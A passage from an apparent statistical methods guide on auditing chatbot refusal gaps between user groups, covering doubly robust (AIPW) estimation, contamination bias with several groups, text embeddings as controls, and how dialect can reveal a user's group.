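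The low weight on requests that come mostly from one group can be a serious drawback for an audit. Suppose B's users send 1,000 requests about a point of religious law that only ten of A's users ask about. These requests are a tenth of everything B's users send, but they get about 0.2% of the weight in θ. If belonging to B raises the chance of refusal most on this subject, θ will barely reflect it.

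### Letting the effect vary

Augmented inverse-propensity weighting (AIPW) estimates an average effect without assuming that the effect is constant. It needs the group propensity m(X) and two predictions of refusal: μ_B(X), learned from B's requests, and μ_A(X), learned from A's. The auditor calculates

μ_B(X) − μ_A(X) + D(Y − μ_B(X)) / m(X) − (1 − D)(Y − μ_A(X)) / (1 − m(X))

for every request and takes the average over the log, which gives the average effect over all requests.

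The first two terms give the predicted effect of the signal on this request. The other two correct the predictions using what the chatbot did. D is 1 for B's requests and 0 for A's, so only one correction applies to each request. Dividing by the propensity makes up for the requests that the group didn't send. For example, if A sends a quarter of the sensitive requests, each of A's sensitive requests gets a weight of four.

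Suppose the learner correctly predicts that the chatbot refuses 34% of B's sensitive requests, but predicts 26% for A when the true figure is 30%. The predicted effect is then 8 points instead of 4. The prediction errors on A's 1,000 sensitive requests average 4 points. Dividing these errors by 0.25 and averaging over all 4,000 sensitive requests gives a correction of 4 points, which brings the estimate back to the true effect. If both refusal predictions are right, the corrections average zero even with the wrong propensities. Statisticians therefore call the method doubly robust. It is also Neyman orthogonal, so it works with machine learning and cross-fitting, as the residual regression does. Ahrens and colleagues warn against the simpler version that uses only the propensities and the actual outcomes, because it isn't orthogonal.

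For the average over B's requests, the auditor instead adds up

[D − (1 − D) × m(X) / (1 − m(X))] × (Y − μ_A(X))

over the whole log and divides by the number of B's requests. This compares B's actual refusals with the refusals predicted under A's treatment, then corrects the prediction by reweighting A's requests to match B's mix. Each of A's sensitive requests counts three times (0.75 / 0.25) and each benign one 0.78 times, so A's 9,000 benign and 1,000 sensitive requests stand in for B's 7,000 and 3,000. With correct predictions, the result is 2.6 points in the original case and 1.6 in the offsetting one. The standard error in the offsetting case is about 0.5 points, so the auditor would detect the harm that θ missed.

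Researchers can easily describe one average effect while using the formula for another. Kireyev, who used AIPW to study how users react to refusals, says he estimates the average effect on conversations in which the model refused, but the formula in his main text is for the average effect across all conversations in the sample.

### Extreme propensities

AIPW is unreliable when one group sends hardly any of the requests of a certain kind. In the religious-law example, each of A's ten requests stands in for 100 of B's. One more refusal among those ten would change the average effect over B's 10,000 requests by one percentage point. If A sent no such requests, the estimate would depend entirely on what the learner extrapolated from other subjects.

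A low effective sample size is a useful warning sign. It is calculated as the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. After reweighting to B's mix in the original log, A's 10,000 requests are equivalent to about 6,900 equally weighted ones. Including the ten religious-law requests reduces that to about 900.

Analysts often limit the weights. Kireyev raised propensities below 0.02 to 0.02 and lowered those above 0.98 to 0.98, so that no conversation could count more than 50 times. This makes the estimate less variable but introduces some bias if the refusal predictions are also wrong. Analysts can also drop requests with extreme propensities, but then the result no longer covers everything B's users ask, and the auditor should describe what is missing. Sometimes neither method is enough. In Kireyev's data, Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, and nearly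 half of the prompts had an estimated refusal probability above 0.9. He left the model out of his main results because too few similar prompts had received an answer. A group audit has a similar problem when almost only B's users raise a subject, and an auditor can solve it by sending those requests under an A identity.

The partially linear model gives such requests almost no weight, so its estimate stays stable. An auditor should report both θ and the AIPW average over B's requests. If the two estimates differ by more than sampling error can explain, either the effect varies across requests or the predictions behind one of them are poor.

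### Estimating effects by topic

Averages can hide where unequal treatment occurs, and a developer needs to know where it occurs to fix it. In the offsetting case, separate estimates are much more informative than any average. They are −2 points for benign requests (standard error 0.15) and +10 points for sensitive ones (standard error 1.7).

Once the auditor has the AIPW values for individual requests, averaging them within a topic gives the average effect for that topic. The standard error again has to allow for several requests from the same user. For the effect on B's requests, the auditor adds up the values from the second formula within the topic and divides by the number of B's requests there. The topics must be defined from the requests alone, because if the chatbot's replies help to define them, the auditor may sort requests by the outcome under study.

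Searching many topics for a significant result can easily produce a false positive. If the signal has no effect in any of 20 topics and the tests are independent, there is a 64% chance that at least one result will be significant at the 5% level. The auditor should therefore choose a short list of topics before looking at refusals by group, and have a reason to expect a difference in each, such as a suspicion that the model refuses political requests according to the user's perceived ideology. The simplest correction for multiple tests divides the 5% by the number of topics. With 20 topics, an effect then has to be about three standard errors from zero to be significant. The 4-point effect on sensitive requests in the original case is 2.4 standard errors from zero, so it would be significant if it were the only one tested, but not if it were one of 20.

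The auditor also has to decide which topics have enough data, and the results should not affect that decision. Kireyev's rules are a good example. For his main results, he required at least 500 refused conversations, an effective sample size of at least 100 for them, and a 95% confidence interval no wider than 12 points. Thirteen of his 19 combinations of model and data source qualified, including the six with no distinguishable effect, and he listed the others in an appendix. Keeping only significant results would have made refusals look more consistently harmful to engagement than they were.

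A significant effect in one topic and an insignificant one in another do not show that the effects differ. In the original case, the estimates for sensitive and benign requests differ by 2 points, with a standard error of 1.7, so we can't conclude from the log that the chatbot treats B worse on sensitive requests than on benign ones. In the offsetting case, the difference is 12 points, about seven standard errors.

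When an auditor estimates the effect separately for many topics, some of the variation in the estimates is noise. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues corrected for this noise in data from Project STAR, an experiment that randomly assigned children in 79 Tennessee schools to different types of class. They subtracted the average squared standard error from the variance of the estimated effects across schools, then took the square root. Small classes raised test scores by about 5 percentile points on average, but the corrected standard deviation across schools was 10.9 points, so the effect varied a great deal. An auditor could use the same calculation to check whether the effect differs between topics by more than noise would explain.

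An auditor with no prior list of topics can use data from half of the users to find topics where the effect seems large, then estimate the effect in those topics with data from the other half. This is a fair test because the auditor chose the topics without using the second half's data.

### Three or more groups in one regression

Auditors often want to compare several groups, such as users from ten countries. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues show that if one group is the reference and each of the others has its own coefficient in a single partially linear model, each coefficient can pick up the effects of the other groups' signals. They call this contamination bias, and more flexible controls do not prevent it.

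Their numerical example involves two schools, but it carries over directly to refusals. Suppose a log contains equal numbers of benign and sensitive requests from three groups:

| Requests | From A | From B | From C | Effect of B signal | Effect of C signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 50% | 5% | 45% | 0 | 0 |
| Sensitive | 10% | 45% | 45% | 0 | 10 points |

The chatbot treats groups A and B identically and refuses group C's sensitive requests 10 points more often. With A as the reference group, the regression still gives B a coefficient of −4.7 points, as if the chatbot favoured B's users.

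This happens because the model allows C only one effect for all requests. It estimates that effect at 2.9 points, which is much too low for C's sensitive requests. The regression partly makes up the difference by overestimating the refusal rate that sensitive requests would have under A's treatment by 5.3 points. Few of A's requests are sensitive, so they do little to correct this error. Most of B's requests are sensitive, and the chatbot refuses them less often than the overestimated rate, so B's coefficient turns negative.

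In general, B's coefficient is a weighted average of B's own effects plus a weighted sum of C's effects, where the weights on C's effects average zero. Here those weights are +0.93 for benign requests and −0.93 for sensitive ones, so the contamination is (0.93 × 0 − 0.93 × 10) / 2, or about −4.7. If C's effect were the same for every request, the weights would cancel and the contamination would be zero. The contamination is also small if the groups send similar mixes of requests, or if the variation in C's effect has little to do with which group sends which requests.

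Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues checked nine published studies. They found no evidence of contamination in the six experiments, but statistically significant contamination in two of the three observational studies of racial disparities. Those two had the most variable propensities, with a standard deviation of 0.31, compared with 0.02 to 0.14 in five of the experiments. A chat log resembles the observational studies because nobody assigns requests to groups at random.

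The easiest remedy is to compare two groups at a time. To estimate B's effect, the auditor drops C's requests and fits the model to A's and B's alone, which gives the correct answer of zero in the example. But coefficients from different pairs are hard to compare, because each pair has its own weights. If the chatbot treated B exactly as it treats C, adding 10 points for sensitive requests and nothing for benign ones, the separate regressions would give 6.4 points for B and 2.6 for C. A ranking of countries built this way could reflect what their users ask rather than how the chatbot treats them.

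To rank groups, the auditor needs the same weights for all of them. One choice is the average over all requests, estimated with AIPW for each group against the reference group. In the last example, it would give 5 points for both B and C. It requires every group to send every kind of request reasonably often, which was not true in six of the nine studies. Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues therefore also propose common weights that favour the kinds of request all the groups send. In their simplest version, which treats every comparison between groups as equally important, the weight is proportional to

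1 / (1/p_A(X) + 1/p_B(X) + 1/p_C(X)),

where p_A(X) is the probability that a request with controls X came from A, and likewise for B and C. If any group rarely sends some kind of request, that kind gets little weight in every comparison. In the example, these weights give 6.3 points for both B and C. The figure differs from 5 because it puts 63% of the weight on sensitive requests instead of 50%, but it ranks the two groups correctly as equal.

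Their R and Stata package, multe, measures the contamination in a regression and calculates these alternatives. It assumes the controls enter linearly, which works when the controls are a set of request categories. If the controls are embeddings, an auditor would have to estimate the propensities with machine learning and apply the same weights.

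## Turning request text into control variables

In the invented log, X is a single label, benign or sensitive, and the auditor knows it. A real log contains only text, so the auditor has to turn each request into numbers, and the regression cannot hold fixed anything those numbers leave out. Having the model's complete input rules out unmeasured confounding, but a poor summary of that input reintroduces it.

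Suppose the auditor sorts the invented requests by topic, such as health, law and programming, and within every topic 10% of A's requests and 30% of B's are sensitive. Controlling for topic then removes none of the confounding, and θ comes out at 8.2 points, the same as the raw gap. A larger log or a better learner would not help, because the topics carry no information about which requests are sensitive.

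An imperfect control can also leave a lot of confounding. Suppose an automatic filter flags 80% of sensitive requests and 5% of benign ones, at the same rates in both groups. Controlling only for this flag gives a θ of 5.0 points, compared with 2.3 when controlling for the true labels. B's unflagged requests still include 600 sensitive ones, compared with 200 for A, so the chatbot would refuse B's unflagged requests more often even if it treated the groups alike.

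### What each kind of control keeps and loses

Topic labels are easy to read and quickly show whether both groups ask about a subject, but they discard all differences within a topic. A "health" label covers both a question about a drug's side effects and a request for help forging a prescription.

Word counts keep more detail, and the auditor can still see what each one measures. In the Mechanical Turk data, the original researchers' controls included 110 hand-built text measures, among them counts of words such as "easy" and "only". Shimizu points out that these counts ignore the surrounding words. For refusals, a count of "kill" would treat a question about how to kill a frozen computer program like a threat. Dawoud and El-Shamy (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, add that keyword matching fails to group similar texts that use different vocabulary.

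Moderation scores measure risk directly, so they should predict many refusals. But they cover only a fixed set of categories. For example, scores for violence and sexual content don't measure whether a request asks for song lyrics, which a chatbot may also refuse to reproduce.

Embeddings take context into account, so they can separate the two uses of "kill". But the individual numbers have no labels, so the auditor can't tell from them what an embedding has left out. Long requests are also a problem. BERT, a widely used language model from Google, reads at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words), and Shimizu cut each task description off at 160. If a user pastes in a long document and puts the risky request at the end, an embedding of the truncated text misses it. Averaging the embeddings of several passages avoids this, but one risky sentence among pages of harmless text may then have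 little effect on the average.

The auditor can also have a language model answer a fixed list of questions about each request, such as "Does the request ask for medical advice?" and "Would a full answer help someone break the law?" *Pragmatic DML with AI-Learned Representations* (Aradillas Fernández, Chernozhukov and colleagues, 2026) includes this among the ways to represent a text (DML stands for double machine learning). The answers are controls with clear meanings, and people can check a sample by hand. However, the controls omit anything the auditor didn't think to ask about. The model that answers should see only the request, without the user's name or the chatbot's reply.

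These options work well together. Adding a moderation score to an embedding discards no information, but each extra control makes the predictions somewhat harder to learn.

### The bias from an incomplete representation

Aradillas Fernández and colleagues give an exact formula for the bias that results from replacing a text with numbers. Let Z be the full text of a request, and let φ stand for every choice that goes into representing it, such as the embedding model or the list of questions. The numbers that come out are Xφ. If θ\* is the average effect of the group signal with the full text held fixed, and θφ is the average effect with only Xφ held fixed, then

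θ\* − θφ = E[(g\* − gφ)(α\* − αφ)].

E is the average over all requests. The other symbols describe two kinds of prediction, each made once with the full text and once with the numbers alone:

- **g\*** is the chance that the chatbot refuses a request, given its full text and the group it came from. **gφ** is the chance of a refusal given only Xφ and the group.
- **α\*** is the balancing weight, which makes each group's requests stand in for the whole log. It is 1/m(Z) for a request from B and −1/(1 − m(Z)) for one from A, where m(Z) is the group propensity given the full text. **αφ** is the same weight with the propensity given only Xφ.

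Suppose we apply the formula to the invented log with an Xφ that contains nothing useful, such as the topic labels. Each group then has a single predicted refusal rate, and every propensity is 0.5.

| Requests | Share of log | g\* | gφ | α\* | αφ | Share × product of differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, benign | 45% | 2% | 4.8% | −1.78 | −2 | −0.28 |
| A, sensitive | 5% | 30% | 4.8% | −4.00 | −2 | −2.52 |
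| B, benign | 35% | 4% | 13.0% | 2.29 | 2 | −0.90 |
| B, sensitive | 15% | 34% | 13.0% | 1.33 | 2 | −2.10 |
| Total | 100% | | | | | −5.80 |

The total of −5.8 points is the difference between the true average effect over all requests, 2.4 points, and the raw gap of 8.2.

If the embedding keeps everything relevant to refusal, g\* − gφ is zero for every request, so every product is zero no matter how wrong the weights are. For example, suppose B's users ask about cricket more often, but the chatbot is no more likely to refuse a question about cricket than any other harmless question. An embedding that omits whether a request is about cricket loses information about the group but doesn't bias the estimate.

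The bias also vanishes if the representation keeps all the information that helps predict the group, because α\* − αφ is then zero. Suppose the chatbot often refuses to write violent stories, but the groups ask for them equally often among otherwise similar requests. Leaving out whether a request is for a violent story makes the refusal predictions worse but doesn't change the weights. Bias arises only when the representation loses information that helps predict both refusals and the group.

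The bias can't exceed the root-mean-square error in g times the root-mean-square error in α. In the table, these are 11.4 points and 0.56, so the limit is 6.4 points, slightly above the actual bias of 5.8. Halving both errors would cut the limit to a quarter.

The partially linear coefficient θ behaves the same way. Using the numbers instead of the full text causes an error in g(X) and an error in the group propensity. If the effect of the signal is constant, the bias in θ is the average product of these two errors, divided by the average squared group residual.

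This resembles the earlier result that errors in learned predictions largely cancel out. But those errors shrink as the log grows, because the learners have more data, whereas a fixed representation omits the same information however large the log is. The confidence interval narrows around θφ, so it covers θ\* reliably only if the bias is small compared with the standard error. An auditor can't check this from the numbers alone, but can calculate how much the missing information would have to matter.

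Very detailed controls can push the group propensities towards 0 and 1, which makes the estimate less precise. A coarser representation may then give a more accurate estimate overall, despite its larger bias.

### Using embeddings trained for another purpose

Most auditors will use an embedding model that somebody else trained for a different task. BERT, for example, was trained to predict hidden words and whether one sentence follows another. Neither task directly rewards keeping the information that determines whether a chatbot refuses.

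Shimizu gives a condition, which he calls transferability, for such an embedding to be good enough. Any embedding that gives predictions within a distance ρ of the best possible ones on its original task must allow predictions within ρ/ν of the best possible ones on the new task. The number ν measures how strong transferability is, and when it is small, a slight error in the original training can become a large error in the audit. An auditor needs the condition to hold both for predicting refusals and for predicting the group.

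When both tasks apply a linear model to the embedding, BERT's word-guessing task has a separate set of coefficients for each of about 30,000 possible tokens. Transferability then requires some combination of these sets to reproduce the coefficients that predict refusals. If one does, then to guess words well, a model must keep the information that refusals depend on. If no combination does, two embeddings can be equally good at guessing words even though one lacks that information.

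Shimizu's theory also assumes that the original training data covered the kinds of text in the new task. This assumption could easily fail in an audit if one group writes in a dialect that is rare in that data.

He simulated what happens when transferability fails. The true coefficient was 0.5, and he estimated it with nine different learners from 5,000 observations. When the original task depended strongly on the relevant parts of the embedding, 95% confidence intervals contained the true value 92% to 95% of the time. When the task did not depend on them at all, the intervals did so at most 5.1% of the time. With 10,000 observations, that share fell to 0.3% or less, as the intervals narrowed around the wrong value.

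### Testing embeddings from different random seeds

Training the same model twice with different random starting values gives two different embeddings. If transferability holds, both should lead to similar estimates of θ, and Shimizu turns this into a test:

1. Obtain several embedding models that differ only in their random seed. Developers have published such sets for BERT and GPT-2, among others.
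2. Divide the log into three parts. For each embedding, train the refusal and group models on one part, then estimate θ separately on each of the other two.
3. For every pair of embeddings, compare the estimate from one embedding on the second part with the estimate from the other on the third part, and divide the difference by its standard error.
4. Take the largest of these differences and compare it with the values that chance alone would produce. A bootstrap finds these values by giving the observations random weights many times, without retraining any models.

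The comparison uses two separate parts of the request data because estimates from the same requests would share most of their sampling error. The shared error would cancel in the difference between the estimates, leaving no proper standard error for that difference.

Shimizu tried the test in simulations with 25 embeddings and a 5% significance level. The more sensitive of two versions wrongly rejected transferability in no more than 3.8% of cases. When the original task was uninformative about the relevant parts of the embedding, this version rejected transferability in only 16% to 34% of cases with 5,000 observations and 45% to 66% with 10,000, so passing the test is weak evidence that transferability holds. The test also can't detect an omission that all the embeddings share, such as when every model cuts requests off at the same length.

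### Learners for embeddings

The embeddings from different seeds also show why Shimizu advises against the lasso. Suppose refusals depend only on the first number, x₁, in an embedding of two numbers. Another model could store x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ instead and perform just as well on its original task, because its final layer can undo the change. Refusals would then depend on both stored numbers. In an embedding of a thousand numbers, such mixing can spread one relevant feature across all of them, and a lasso that keeps only a few will lose part of it.

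Ridge regression keeps every number in the embedding, and a neural network starts by forming weighted sums of the numbers, so neither method requires the relevant information to be concentrated in a few of them. In Shimizu's simulation with embeddings of 200 numbers, coverage of the lasso's 95% intervals fell from 92.1% with the true embedding to 83.9% with one that a network had learned. Coverage for ridge regression was 95.4% with the true embedding and 94.8% with the learned one.

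The evidence on decision trees is mixed. Dawoud and El-Shamy simulated 2,000 freelancers whose profile texts reflected their ability. Able and motivated freelancers were more likely to take a training course, which raised monthly earnings by $557 on average. Simply comparing those who took the course with those who didn't gave an estimate of $1,156, and adjusting for structured data such as experience lowered it to $866. When they added text embeddings to a partially linear model, the estimate was $690 with decision trees and $615 with a neural network. They conclude that neural networks are essential for adjusting for text.

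That is too strong a conclusion from one invented dataset with profiles written from templates. In the Mechanical Turk data, XGBoost, a tree-based learner, was the best predictor of how quickly tasks found workers with each of the seven sets of controls Shimizu used. Trees also did at least as well as neural networks in his simulations when transferability was strong.

The Mechanical Turk results also show why checking both predictions is important. With XGBoost, R² for the time to find workers was between 0.84 and 0.86 for all seven sets of controls, while R² for pay, the treatment in that study, varied from 0.29 to 0.41. An auditor who compared embeddings only by how well they predict refusals might rate several as equally good even though some were much worse at predicting the group.

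### When tuning for prediction makes the bias worse

An auditor may want to improve an embedding by fine-tuning the model, which means training it further to predict the refusals in the log. In *Estimating Wage Disparities Using Foundation Models*, Vafa, Athey and Blei (2024) show that this can increase omitted-variable bias. They studied how much of the hourly wage gap between American women and men remains when comparing people with the same career history. They represented these histories with CAREER, a model trained on 24 million online résumés to predict a worker's next job.

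Their formula for the bias has the same structure as that of Aradillas Fernández and colleagues, with wages in place of refusals. Fine-tuning CAREER only to predict wages reduces one of the two errors without addressing the other. The model can discard parts of a career history that predict wages weakly but gender strongly. Unless it recovers the exact relationship between career history and wages, the remaining bias can be arbitrarily large.

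The earlier example of requests that mention a medicine shows how this could happen in an audit. Such mentions explain only about 0.03% of the variation in refusals, so a model tuned to predict refusals does almost as well without them. But they are far more common among B's requests, and leaving them out adds about half a point to θ.

Vafa and colleagues therefore developed fine-tuning methods that aim to reduce the bias itself. In experiments on partly synthetic data, these methods gave better estimates than ordinary fine-tuning. In real survey data, they found that full career histories explained more of the wage gap than the usual summaries, such as years of experience.

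### Rules for tuning on the same log

Another problem with tuning on the log is that it makes the embedding depend on the data, and therefore also the quantity θφ that the auditor is estimating. The same problem arises if the auditor rewrites the list of questions after seeing how well the answers predict refusals, since this also tunes the representation. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues describe three ways to get valid confidence intervals.

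**Fixed-menu fine-tuning** repeats the tuning within cross-fitting. The auditor decides on the whole procedure in advance, then tunes one model for refusals and another for the balancing weights on each set of training folds. To tune the weights, they minimise the average of

α² − 2(α_B − α_A),

where α is the request's weight, and α_B and α_A are the weights it would have if it came from B or from A. The true weights give the lowest value. For θ, the auditor can minimise the squared error of the group predictions instead. This approach uses the whole log, but the learners have to come close to the best predictions that any combination of the candidate representations could give.

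**Joint-loss tuning** trains one shared embedding for both prediction tasks on each set of training folds. It minimises the sum of the two errors, each divided by a measure of its normal size so that the choice of units doesn't determine which one dominates. The embeddings can differ between folds, so the method estimates the average θφ across folds. The fitted predictions must converge as the log grows, but they can do so at any speed. The auditor can check for convergence by comparing predictions and estimates between folds.

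In **double representation selection**, the auditor sets aside part of the log for tuning. On that part, the auditor uses any method to choose one embedding for refusals and one for the group, then joins them and makes no further changes. The auditor then computes the estimate on the rest of the log. The idea comes from Belloni and colleagues' double selection of controls. The interval is valid for θφ however unstable the tuning was. Reserving between a fifth and a half of the log makes the standard error about 10% to 40% larger. This is probably the safest choice for a company with millions of conversations.

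Aradillas Fernández and colleagues tried all three approaches on 186,335 price changes for clothes and shoes sold on Amazon, to estimate how strongly a product's sales rank responds to its price. Their controls came from product descriptions, photographs and attributes such as brand. The choice of representation made little difference in this case. Without tuning, the estimates ranged from −1.167 to −1.137, depending on which sources they used. The three approaches gave −1.129, −1.129 and −1.146, with standard errors of about 0.02.

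### Patent examiners as a precedent

The closest precedent for auditing refusals this way is a study of US patent examiners, who must judge an application mainly on its text but can see the inventors' names. Avivi (2024), in *Are Patent Examiners Gender Neutral?*, analysed more than 1.2 million applications filed between late 2000 and the end of 2013. The outcome was first-round approval, which 8.3% of applications received. Avivi left out later rounds because women are less likely to resubmit after a rejection. An audit of chatbots that uses only first messages avoids a similar problem.

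Avivi represented the text with a version of BERT that Google had trained on more than 100 million patents. The model embedded each paragraph, and Avivi averaged the embeddings separately for the description of the invention and for the legal claims, which gave 2,046 numbers per application. Avivi chose which layers of the model to use by comparing how well they predicted both approval and the presence of a woman on the team, which is consistent with the bias formula.

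Teams with at least one woman had a first-round approval rate about 2 percentage points lower than other teams. Adjusting for more than 8,000 indicators of the examining unit, year and technology class shrank the gap to 0.35 points. With the text embeddings as controls instead, the gap was 0.1 points (standard error 0.07) and no longer distinguishable from zero. These estimates came from ordinary linear regression, but a partially linear model with neural networks also showed no significant gap. The 2,046 embedding values predicted approval and gender better than the 8,000 indicators did, so even very fine subject categories had missed relevant content.

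Avivi can't test directly whether the embeddings contain everything relevant, but did test whether they account for known differences between applications. Teams with women were more common in some technology centres than in others, and their claims differed in length from other teams' claims. These differences disappeared after adjusting for the embeddings. An auditor of refusals could run the same check by hand-labelling a sample of requests as benign or sensitive. In the invented log with only topic labels as controls, the check would show that B's requests are 20 percentage points more likely to be sensitive than A's within the same topic. The check can only find omissions that the auditor thinks to look for.

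The result does not show that examiners ignored gender. Avivi inferred gender from first names and could classify only 75% of them. The comparison group included teams whose gender was unknown, which probably made any gap look smaller. The adjusted gap can also combine disparate treatment with disparate impact, because examiners may respond to something else associated with gender, such as ethnicity. An auditor who has a chatbot's complete input is better able to separate the two. If examiners undervalue the subjects women tend to work on, an estimate that holds the text fixed will not show it.

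The average of roughly zero also hid gaps in both directions. Between 2001 and 2003, applications from teams with women were 0.8 percentage points less likely to win first-round approval than comparable applications from teams without women, but the gap had closed by 2005. Examiners with up to five years' experience favoured teams with women by 0.7 to 1 point, while those with more than twelve years' experience favoured teams without women. After a correction for sampling noise, the gap had a standard deviation of 2.3 points across examiners, more than a quarter of the average approval rate for teams without women.

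Users reach a chatbot through different model versions and system prompts, and some of these may disadvantage a group that others favour. An auditor should therefore estimate the refusal gap separately for each version and prompt that has enough data.

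## When the wording of a request reveals the user's group

If the group signal is a dialect, a language or a self-description, the text of a request contains both the content the auditor wants to hold fixed and the signal whose effect the auditor wants to measure. Controlling for the whole text then leaves nothing to compare, because requests with the same text also have the same signal.

Suppose B's users write in Singapore English and A's users in standard English. One of B's users asks "Can take two of these tablets or not?" and one of A's asks "Can I take two of these tablets?" A good model can predict each sender's group from the text, so the group propensity m(X) is 1 for B's request and 0 for A's. If this holds throughout the log, every group residual is zero and Robinson's formula divides zero by zero. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap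 Violations*, describe the same problem in estimating the effect of writing a polite email. Politeness is a property of the text, so the full text always determines it.

Near-perfect prediction of the user's group is almost as bad as perfect prediction. If every propensity in the invented log were 0.02 or 0.98, the squared group residuals would sum to 392 instead of 4,687.5. The standard error of θ would rise from 0.38 to 1.3 points, and an estimate of 2.3 points would no longer be distinguishable from zero. The auditor would need 12 times as many requests to restore the original precision.

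Adding controls makes it more plausible that nothing important is missing, but it also makes the group easier to predict, as D'Amour, Ding and colleagues (2017) point out in *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates*. Even irrelevant detail can push estimated propensities toward 0 or 1. In a simulation by Zhang and Cai (2025), in *Text Rationalization for Robust Causal Effect Estimation*, treatment depended on a single hidden variable with good overlap, but the analyst saw only noisy stand-ins for it. As the number of stand-ins grew, more of the estimated propensities fell below 0.03 or above 0.97.

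Ordinary text can reveal a person's group without any obvious marker. Gerhardt, Marcowitz-Bitton and colleagues (2024), in *Gendered Words and Grant Rates*, found that a model could often identify an inventor's gender from the text of a patent application without the name. Subject matter also differed by gender, and 85% of subject clusters dominated by women had abnormally high rejection rates, compared with 45% of those dominated by men. An auditor of patent decisions would need to control for subject matter, but not for gendered phrasing if that were the signal under study.

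### How text controls can hide unequal treatment

When wording predicts the group only imperfectly, the regression produces an estimate, but it can be wrong. Suppose account data record each user's group, and 90% of group B's requests and 10% of group A's are in the dialect. The groups ask for the same things, and the chatbot refuses requests in the dialect 3 percentage points more often, whoever sends them. B's refusal rate is therefore 2.4 points higher than A's.

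If the auditor controls for an embedding that captures the dialect, the regression compares B's dialect requests with A's. The chatbot treats these alike, so θ is zero. Many analysts would accept the propensities of 0.1 and 0.9, and the standard error is only about 0.6 points. The auditor would report a fairly precise null result for a chatbot that penalises the dialect.

Whether controlling for dialect is an error depends on which signal the auditor is studying. An auditor who wants the effect of a name stored in the chatbot's memory should control for dialect, because it is then a confounder, but one who wants the effect of dialect itself should not. For doubtful cases, Ayres has proposed keeping a possible proxy in the regression but capping its coefficient at a justifiable level. Jung and colleagues reply that such caps are difficult to choose and defend. Setting them for the unlabelled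 numbers in an embedding would be even harder.

### Keeping only what predicts refusals

Gui and Veitch's solution is to discard the parts of the text that reveal the treatment but are not needed to predict the outcome. Adapted to refusals, their method has two stages:

1. Train a language model to make two predictions for each request: the chance of a refusal if it came from A, learned from A's requests, and the chance if it came from B, learned from B's.
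2. Use these two predicted chances as the only controls. Predict the group from them, and estimate the average effect on B's requests with AIPW.

If the predictions are perfect, every benign request in the invented log gets the pair 2% and 4%, and every sensitive one gets 30% and 34%, regardless of dialect. The propensities are then 0.4375 and 0.75 again, and the estimate is the correct 2.6 points.

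The method assumes that the text contains everything that influences both the signal and the refusal, and that the chatbot always recognises the signal. It also assumes that some of the wording depends only on the group, and that the rest of the text is not enough to identify the group. In practice, the model also has to extrapolate from requests in standard English to predict how the chatbot would treat "Can take two of these tablets or not?" if it came from A. If B's users write in Portuguese and A's in English, it has to extrapolate from one language to the other, which is plausible only if it represents translations of the same request in nearly the same way. The log contains no refusals that could test either prediction.

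Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon reviews with simulated outcomes. Their 95% confidence intervals contained the true effect in 57% to 87% of simulations, depending on the setting. That is far better than the 0% to 2% they got from the outcome predictions alone, but still below the 95% that such intervals should reach.

Gui and Veitch also train the language model to predict the treatment, so that it doesn't discard confounders that predict the outcome only weakly. Vafa and colleagues showed that this is a real danger when estimating the wage gap. But the extra task is disputed because it also rewards the model for keeping the signal that reveals the treatment. When Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026) ran the method on other Amazon reviews in *The Confounder Trap*, typically only 2% to 6% of the propensities were between 0.1 and 0.9.

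Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, ran into a similar problem when they applied Gui and Veitch's method to 5,291 ratings of political candidates' biographies. Every propensity was below 0.01 or above 0.99, and the method estimated that a military background raised a candidate's rating by 46 points on a 100-point scale. Imai and Nakamura instead learn a compact summary of the text from the outcome alone, then predict the treatment from that summary. Their estimate was a more believable 4.9 points.

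Leaving out the extra task isn't always safe either. In Neubrander and colleagues' simulations, an older method without it had almost the same bias as no adjustment (0.153 and 0.151 in one setting). An auditor can't know in advance which error will be larger, so it makes sense to fit the model with and without the task and check whether each version balances hand-labelled content between the groups.

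The model that produces the embedding can matter as much as the method. Imai and Nakamura (2025), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, studied 75,324 posts on the Chinese site Weibo to find out how having a post censored affects a user's later posts. Censorship increased the rate of later censorship when the analysis used text representations from two large language models, but appeared to reduce that rate when it used Sentence-BERT, a widely used embedding model.

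### Rewriting requests before embedding them

An auditor can also remove the signal from the text by having a language model rewrite every request in plain standard English, then embedding the rewritten version. The refusals are still the chatbot's responses to the original requests, so the outcome includes any reaction to the dialect.

Neubrander and colleagues prove that this kind of approach preserves overlap when the altered text carries no information about the treatment beyond what the true confounders carry, and the confounders themselves overlap. Their own version deletes or masks listed words, such as "loved" and "hated" when the treatment is a review's sentiment. In simulations with topic models, which describe each document by its mix of topics, deletion reduced the share of documents with a propensity outside the range from 0.1 to 0.9 from almost all to 1.7%. The bias of AIPW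 fell from 0.020 to 0.009, for a true effect of 0.5. But if only B's requests contain listed words, masking those words still identifies B.

A word list would not work for the tablet question, because it differs from standard English only in grammar. Rewriting can change the grammar, but it may also change the content. It is unclear from the Singapore English version who will take the tablets, so the rewriter has to choose a wording such as "Can I" or "Can my child", and the chatbot might treat those questions differently.

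Translation can cause similar problems. Suppose B's users write in Portuguese, and the translation software turns a slang word for a drug into "medicine" in 600 of B's 3,000 sensitive requests, making them look benign. In the invented log, θ would rise from 2.3 to 4.3 points. Even if the chatbot treated the two groups alike, θ would be 1.9 points. Bilingual readers should check a sample of the translations, with extra attention to sensitive requests.

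The auditor should have both groups' requests rewritten, because if only B's were, the rewriter's style would identify B. If the groups write in different languages, the auditor could have both translated into a third. The measured effect will include the chatbot's reaction to every difference the rewriting removes. If B's users write in a dialect and are also blunter, and the rewriter makes everyone equally polite, θ measures the chatbot's reaction to the dialect and the bluntness together.

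### Removing the group from the embedding

Some methods edit the embedding instead of the text. One of them, LEACE, removes everything that a linear model could use to predict the group. Neubrander and colleagues found that using LEACE produced the same estimate as making no adjustment, with a bias of 0.110. This is unsurprising, because a confounder has to be related to the group, so erasing everything related to the group also erases the confounders.

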